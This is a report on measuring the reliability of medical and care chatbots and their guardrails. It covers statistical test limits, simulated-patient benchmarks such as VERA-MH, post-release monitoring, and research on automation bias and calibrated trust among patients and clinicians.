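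Multiplying the failure rates of two layers gives their joint failure rate only if the layers fail independently, and proving that they do takes as long as measuring the joint failure rate directly. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions should fail together once in ten billion hours. If they really fail together once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing will most likely show no joint failure. The engineers would conclude that the versions were independent and greatly overestimate the system's reliability.

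Guardrails are easier to assess than flight software because they fail far more often. If two checks each miss 5% of dangerous messages, a test with 1,000 such messages should show about three joint misses if the checks are independent and about 17 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The company should therefore run both checks on the same cases and count the joint misses, rather than calculate them from each check's own miss rate. A test of this size can show whether the pair misses one case in 60 or one in 400, but it can't show that the rate is as low as one in 100,000.

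*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) also cites a result that can put an upper limit on the rate of harm from tests of separate parts, without assuming that the parts fail independently. If harm occurs only when two parts both fail, 150,000 clean tests of each part give the same limit as 300,000 clean tests of the whole system. The formula adds the numbers of tests instead of multiplying the failure rates. It also requires that neither part failed in any test, so it can't be used for a filter that misses 5% of what it should catch.

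### Why good test results can mislead

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the test cases resemble real use, that the tests are independent of each other, and that the grader detects every failure. Chatbot tests often violate all three assumptions.

Simulated cases tend to be too clear-cut. Nelson and colleagues' crisis filter raised far more false alarms on messages written by people than on simulated ones. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would raise 141,000 false alarms per million messages written by people, compared with 8,000 per million simulated messages.

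A developer could reach 300,000 tests by rewording 30 questions 10,000 times each, but the results would mostly concern those 30 questions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that some AI companies' published safety results count repeated attempts at the same task, which can't replace independent tests. It adds that a 0% failure rate can't be interpreted without the number of tests.

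A good test covers many different cases and tries each one several times, because a model can answer the same question differently the next time. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), models that were repeatedly given the same prompts failed about 5.5% of the time, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the rate by the expected number of queries to estimate how many failures a service will have under each of three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful replies, the next adds replies that should have been refusals, and the broadest adds gibberish. If the home-care assistant leaves out the pharmacist's number, that would not count as a failure under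 any of these, so the company needs its own definition.

Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model used as a grader overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it makes the same mistake. If the grader and the assistant both treat one extra tablet of a blood thinner as harmless, the test will record no failure.

### Simulated patients

A test made of single messages can't show whether an assistant gives in after the fourth request or notices a danger that comes up late. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a test from the mental-health company Spring Health, therefore uses simulated users to assess how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal.

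Clinicians helped to create 100 personas that differ in age, isolation, recent troubles and willingness to talk about suicide. Thirty have a high risk of suicide, 30 a medium risk, 30 a low risk, and ten have none. A language model plays each persona in two conversations of up to 30 turns. A second model then answers up to 35 narrow questions about each conversation, such as whether the chatbot failed to ask about safety. The questions cover five areas:

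- noticing a possible risk
- asking about it directly
- guiding the person to human help
- being supportive
- respecting the limits of what an AI should do

Because the judge answers one question at a time, a developer can see which fault lowered the score. A complete run costs about $220 per chatbot, so a company can afford to repeat it after every update.

Playing a convincing patient is hard for a model. The first simulated users wrote several tidy paragraphs per message and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then told them to write in character and to leave if the conversation stopped being useful. Many did leave, apparently frustrated.

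Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version with ten personas. Six Spring Health clinicians rated 90 conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77, and the main judge model's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. But the four judge models tested caught only 77% to 85% of the cases that the clinicians rated as having high potential for harm.

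If a judge catches 80% of failures, a run with no reported failures needs 375,000 conversations to support the same limit on the failure rate that 300,000 would support with a judge that caught them all. This assumes the judge's misses are random. If it always misses one kind of failure, more conversations won't reveal it. The judge will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly marks 1% of safe conversations as harmful, someone has to read about 3,000 flagged conversations before the company can call a run of 300,000 clean.

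The simulated users were less varied than planned. Clinicians' ratings of how openly the users spoke about suicide matched the users' instructions only 36.5% of the time. This is a serious weakness, because people who only hint at suicide are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise. The clinicians also rated the realism of the users' communication at an average of 2.9 out of 5.

Even a perfect result on the current version would leave a lot of uncertainty. Of its 200 conversations, 180 involve a persona at some risk, so the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1.7%. If both conversations with a persona tend to go the same way, they count as only 90 independent tests, and the limit is about 3.3%. The personas are also public, so a developer can tune a chatbot to them, and they mainly reflect life in the United States.

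VERA-MH scores only the chatbot's text, not pop-up messages or handovers to a person, so a crisis banner like the one in Ash would not affect the score, whether or not it worked. A home-care company should test the whole product with simulated families. Some of them could mention the double dose halfway through a complaint about the rota, and the test should continue until a named nurse has the case.

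### Monitoring after every change

Clean test results apply only to the version tested. Butler and Finelli point out that fixing a fault creates a new program, so engineers must either test it afresh or extrapolate from how quickly earlier fixes reduced the failure rate. With a language model, a change can also make something else worse, as when Lyu and colleagues' revision increased over-refusal.

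Belli and colleagues warn that suppliers can change a model without notice, and that the software around it may change even if the version number is fixed. An update could also affect the test itself if the same supplier provides the simulated patients or the judge.

After any change to the model, the rules or the knowledge base, the company should therefore repeat its tests on the same cases and look at each result that differs. The test set has to be fairly large. If a company used different cases each time, it would need more than 400 dangerous messages in each test to have a good chance of noticing that a filter's miss rate had risen from 5% to 10%. Using the same cases usually reduces that number.

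Users and their questions also change, for example when people start asking about a new drug or a care home begins using an assistant designed for families. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, recommend running a monitor alongside the released model to detect unusual inputs, shifts in what people send, and failed outputs.

Reading a random sample of conversations is necessary, but it is a poor way to find rare misses. In the example at the start of this section, OpenAI's moderation tool would let through 540 dangerous messages among almost a million harmless ones. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the messages it had passed would more likely than not find no dangerous ones, even though the tool had missed over half of all the dangerous messages. The company can also regularly send known dangerous messages through the live system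 from a test account, and have people read the conversations that a different kind of check flags as suspicious.

Complaints reveal faults that no tester thought of, but they don't show how common those faults are. Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily once a medicine is on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Three complaints about a model's answers on blood thinners could mean it gave three bad answers or 300. To find out, the company would have to search its records for similar conversations.

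## How error rates and trust affect each other

Tests can estimate how many errors guardrails let through, but not how much harm those errors do, because people catch some of them before they cause harm. How many they catch depends partly on how much they trust the system.

Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They argue that people fall back on trust when a system is too complex to understand fully, as language models are for almost everyone who uses them. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), gave the standard names to the two ways trust can go wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, as when a daughter gives her mother another blood thinner tablet because the assistant sounded sure. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, as when a nurse closes overdose alerts without reading them.

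Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a common cause of misuse. The same person can trust a product's advice on drug interactions too much and its reminders too little.

### Why fewer errors need not mean much less harm

The share of outputs with an error that nobody catches is:

uncaught errors = error rate × share of errors that people fail to notice

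The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the formula.

| | Error rate | Share of errors noticed | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Newer model | 2% | 10% | 1.8% |

The newer model makes 60% fewer errors, but only 10% fewer get past people. If its error rate were 3% and people still noticed only 10% of its errors, errors would get through at a rate of 2.7%, up from 2% with the older model. In this example, the company can be sure of an improvement only if the newer model's error rate is below 2%, because then fewer errors would get through even if people noticed none.

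When a model makes fewer errors, people may notice a smaller share of them for two reasons. One is that someone who has checked 50 summaries and found nothing wrong is likely to read the next one less carefully. The other is that the remaining errors may be harder to spot. Suppose three of the older model's five errors per 100 are obvious, such as gibberish in place of a name, and the other two are plausible. If the newer model makes only the two plausible errors, a reader who is just as careful as before may catch neither. Guardrails can have the same effect, since fixed rules remove errors with a recognisable form and leave the ones that look right.

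A better model also gets more use. The older model in the table leaves 20 uncaught errors in 1,000 summaries. If the company is pleased enough with the newer model to use it for 2,000 summaries, 36 errors go uncaught.

None of this is a reason to prefer a worse model. Where people already notice almost no errors, as when a patient uses a voice assistant alone, a more accurate model can't reduce checking much, so harm should fall roughly in line with the error rate. The formula matters most where a company relies on a human reader as a safeguard. Such a company could measure the share of errors noticed by planting known errors in the drafts its staff review, then removing any they miss before the drafts go into a record.

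### How well the public judges medical answers

The public seems to reject few bad medical answers. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 questions and doctors' answers from an online health forum and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four doctors rated the model's answers for accuracy. The study later appeared in *NEJM AI* as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025).

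In one experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who or what had written them.

| Average rating | Doctors' answers | Accurate model answers | Less accurate model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy, out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice, out of 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People rejected 13% of the less accurate answers and 5% of the accurate ones. If their trust had been well calibrated, there would be a wide gap between the last two columns. In a separate experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or a model had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

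The 13% is only a rough estimate of how many errors people notice, because an answer counted as less accurate if three of the four doctors marked it "maybe", and many of these answers may not have been plainly wrong. Participants may have preferred the model to the doctors partly because its answers were clearer. Some of the doctors' answers were full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand. The participants were mostly under 50 and were imagining themselves as the patient. GPT-3 is also very old, though a newer model's mistakes are probably no easier to spot.

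Too much trust is only part of the problem. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read one or two of ten written scenarios, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

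When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

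The models often lacked information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out part of the scenario. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their score when they had the full scenario.

People then failed to use much of what the models had got right. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that people listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they picked out the right suggestions only slightly better than chance. In the same conversation, people accepted wrong suggestions (misuse) and dropped right ones (disuse). One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

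The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room and had no other answer to compare that advice with.

These three models are out of date, and a newer one that asks more questions might get more of the story from users. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated users, whose scores were higher and only weakly related to the results with real people. Companies that test newer models with simulated patients can therefore miss failures caused by how people use the answers.

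Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, concludes that the public needs to learn how to use these tools, and discusses what the NHS could do about it. Teaching people could help them describe their symptoms more fully. It is more doubtful that it would help them catch wrong answers, given how trained doctors performed when researchers tested them.

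### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

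Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three sound recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the three flawed ones lowered scores on their cases by an average of about 28 points.

The trial can't show that wrong advice is worse than none, because the comparison group had correct advice on every case. Part of the gap between the groups therefore comes from the other doctors missing out on that help, rather than from harm done by the errors. A tool that was wrong half the time would also be far worse than most products, although doctors who used it for weeks would have more chance to notice how unreliable it was.

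Trust built on early success can make the effect very large. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
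|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The suggestions were simulated, not produced by a language model, so the figures measure how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, not how often a real product misleads them.

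Wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals who were less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they worked without it. The same review notes that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check. A care worker can see at a glance whether a note names the right resident, but checking a summary of ten years of illness would take an hour with the records. The worker is therefore more likely to accept the summary.

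Doctors don't always defer to the model, though. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had access to it missed most of the possible benefit.

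*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some reassuring evidence from real consultations. In this trial, a chatbot prepared information before patients saw a specialist. The researchers could do little better than guess from the specialists' notes which patients had used the chatbot, which suggests that the specialists were not copying its assessments wholesale. But the researchers did not plant errors, and a doctor who occasionally accepted a false statement would not have changed the overall pattern of the notes.

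### False alarms and abandoned systems

People who see too many false alarms start to ignore the real ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The best-documented example in medicine is prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the research and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

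Doctors are often right to override an alert, since many alerts concern risks that they already know about or that don't apply to the patient. But dismissing alerts can become a habit, and a doctor may then dismiss a serious one just as quickly.

Ignored alarms can change which filter is better. In the earlier example, Llama-Guard-3-1B caught 986 of 1,000 dangerous messages and OpenAI's moderation tool caught 460, but nearly all of Llama-Guard's alarms were false. Suppose nurses read every alarm from the moderation tool but only 45% of Llama-Guard's, because the false ones have worn them out. They would then see about 444 of the dangerous messages with Llama-Guard and 460 with the moderation tool. The 45% is invented, but a company can measure the real figure from its own logs.

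Misses and false alarms damage trust in different ways. False alarms make people slower to respond when an alarm sounds. When a system rarely misses, people learn to stop looking while it is silent, which makes the few misses more dangerous.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences* cites research suggesting that people may keep depending on an automated aid when its reliability falls below about 75%, even if they would do better to ignore it. The smallest LingSante guard model was around that level, getting one verdict in four wrong on false medical statements.

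In social care, conversational failures alone can put people off. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, 2025) reports on a talking robot in a Paris day hospital for older people. Ten patients tried a version with a conventional dialogue system, and 18 others tried an updated version that added a language model.

| | Before the update | With the language model |
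|---|---|---|
| Exchanges without any error | 27.8% | 70.2% |
| Robot failed to understand | 47.2% | 17.0% |
| Robot broke off mid-sentence | 0% | 14.9% |
| Successful exchanges | 25.0% | 74.5% |
| Acceptability, from 6 to 30 | 12.8 | 20.8 |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 40.0 | 60.4 |

Acceptability rose as errors fell, though it stayed below 25.8, the usual threshold for high acceptability. This doesn't prove that fewer errors caused the rise, because the two groups were small and contained different people, and the update also improved the on-screen transcript. But acceptability was higher after successful exchanges (21.6) than after failed ones (17.4).

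Patients could notice most of the errors in the study, such as silence, an irrelevant answer or half a sentence. None of the study's four categories covered a fluent, relevant answer that was false. If the robot had confidently given the wrong appointment time, the exchange could have counted as a success and might have raised the patient's opinion of the robot. Because trust depends on the errors people see, a language model that removes the noticeable errors can gain trust faster than it gains accuracy.

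Some patients blamed themselves when the robot failed. One asked, "Am I speaking loud enough?", and another wondered whether a face mask was the problem. People who think a failure is their fault are unlikely to report it, so a company that relies on complaints will underestimate how often its product fails older users.

In *Between reality and delusion* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and colleagues, 2025), 34 older adults in Sweden talked to a companion robot that ran on GPT-3.5. Its interruptions, repetition and false statements left them frustrated, confused and worried. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (Larubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025) cites research in which older people preferred to learn a device without making mistakes. When an assistant made them start again without explaining what had gone wrong, some changed how they used it to avoid errors, which made it harder to learn. In another study it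 cites, older people wanted assistants to handle only low-risk health questions. Given the evidence on wrong answers, this caution is fairly well calibrated, and designers don't need to overcome it.

### Who loses trust when the model is wrong

In care, people who pass on a model's advice often risk their relationship with the person they are helping. Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, held workshops with 16 peer specialists and 10 service users at an organisation in New Jersey. Peer specialists have experienced mental illness or addiction themselves and help others in similar situations, for example with finding food, housing or someone to talk to. The researchers used comic strips to discuss how a language model that recommends support might fit into this work.

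The peer specialists expected to "become the face of the mistake". If the model suggested a service in another town with no bus route, the service user would hear the suggestion from the peer specialist and might conclude that the specialist didn't understand their life. One specialist said that a wild or invented answer would "a hundred percent lessen the trust" between specialist and service user. In a close community, word of a single failure could spread quickly.

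Trust in a person can also extend to a model. Participants thought that service users would be more willing to try a model if someone they trusted showed them how. That is useful when the model is right, but it weakens a check on the model's mistakes. The service user believes the advice because the peer specialist has been reliable about other things, while the specialist may have passed it on because the model sounded certain. Possibly neither has examined it. The same could happen when a home-care worker reads the assistant's answer aloud to a client.

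Participants also worried that a service user could trust the model over the peer specialist if the model sounded more expert, even when the specialist knew from experience that its advice wouldn't work.

They suggested talking to the person first and bringing in the model later, or using it only to prepare between meetings. They also suggested that if the model makes a mistake, the specialist should say so openly and use the moment to repair the relationship. These suggestions are sensible, but the workshops recorded what people expected to happen and did not measure trust before and after a real error. The suggestions also leave the blame uneven, since a peer specialist would be apologising for software that someone else chose.

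### Design remedies

A useful remedy for misplaced trust makes people doubt wrong answers more than right ones. If it raises or lowers trust in all answers equally, people may just go from accepting too many wrong answers to rejecting too many right ones, or the reverse.

The format of a model's explanation affects how accurately doctors diagnose. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) showed radiologists a model's suggestions in several formats (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was 12.2% higher than without a model and 7.2% higher than with an unexplained suggestion. Radiologists did worse with a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors are used to, and *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that the list made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

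A specialist can test step-by-step reasoning, but a patient may just be impressed by it. According to the review that covers the 223 professionals, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes raise trust in wrong advice. Citations carry the same risk, because a reader may trust an answer for having sources without ever opening them. A link to the exact line of the care plan should help more than a list of documents, because it makes checking quicker.

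In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

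The benefit of showing a model's stated uncertainty depends on it appearing where the mistakes are, which it did not in Hakim and colleagues' translations. Developers should test whether stated uncertainty predicts mistakes before showing it to anyone.

A fixed disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. At most it lowers trust in general. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* notes that people in many fields become wary of content when they learn AI produced it. Yet in a further experiment by Shekar and colleagues, in which 100 people saw answers labelled as coming from a doctor, from AI or from a doctor assisted by AI, the labels had little effect on most ratings. Tessa's disclaimer did not make its weight-loss advice safe. A disclaimer may still be worth having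 for honesty, but a company shouldn't count on it to reduce risk.

Making people think before they see the machine's answer seems to reduce overreliance on it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave 199 people a task about healthier meals. Some had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply received a suggestion with an explanation, but they liked these designs least.

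Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried a related approach with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the model assessed each case independently, and the model then wrote a comparison of the two opinions. Clinicians who worked this way averaged 82% to 85%, depending on whose opinion came first, compared with 75% with conventional resources. This is good evidence that the approach improves diagnoses, but it doesn't show how many of the model's errors the clinicians caught.

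Pauses suit decisions that are rare and serious. A care worker who had to write an opinion before every routine note would soon type anything to get past the box, treating the pause as another alarm to dismiss. A delay would also be dangerous for someone reporting a possible overdose.

"Verified" labels carry the clearest risk of raising trust without raising accuracy. In Shekar and colleagues' label experiment, people trusted accurate model answers more when the label named a doctor as the author, although the text was the same. The label did not significantly raise trust in the less accurate answers, which is mildly encouraging, but with 100 people divided among three labels, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

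A "verified" badge on a guardrailed reply could mislead readers, who may take it to mean that the advice is right for them. The potentially harmful replies that passed every rule in Wu and colleagues' test could all have carried such a badge. A label that names the check and its limits would be safer, for example "Tablet name matches the care plan of 3 May; dose not checked". A care worker who reads that knows to check the dose before giving the next tablet.
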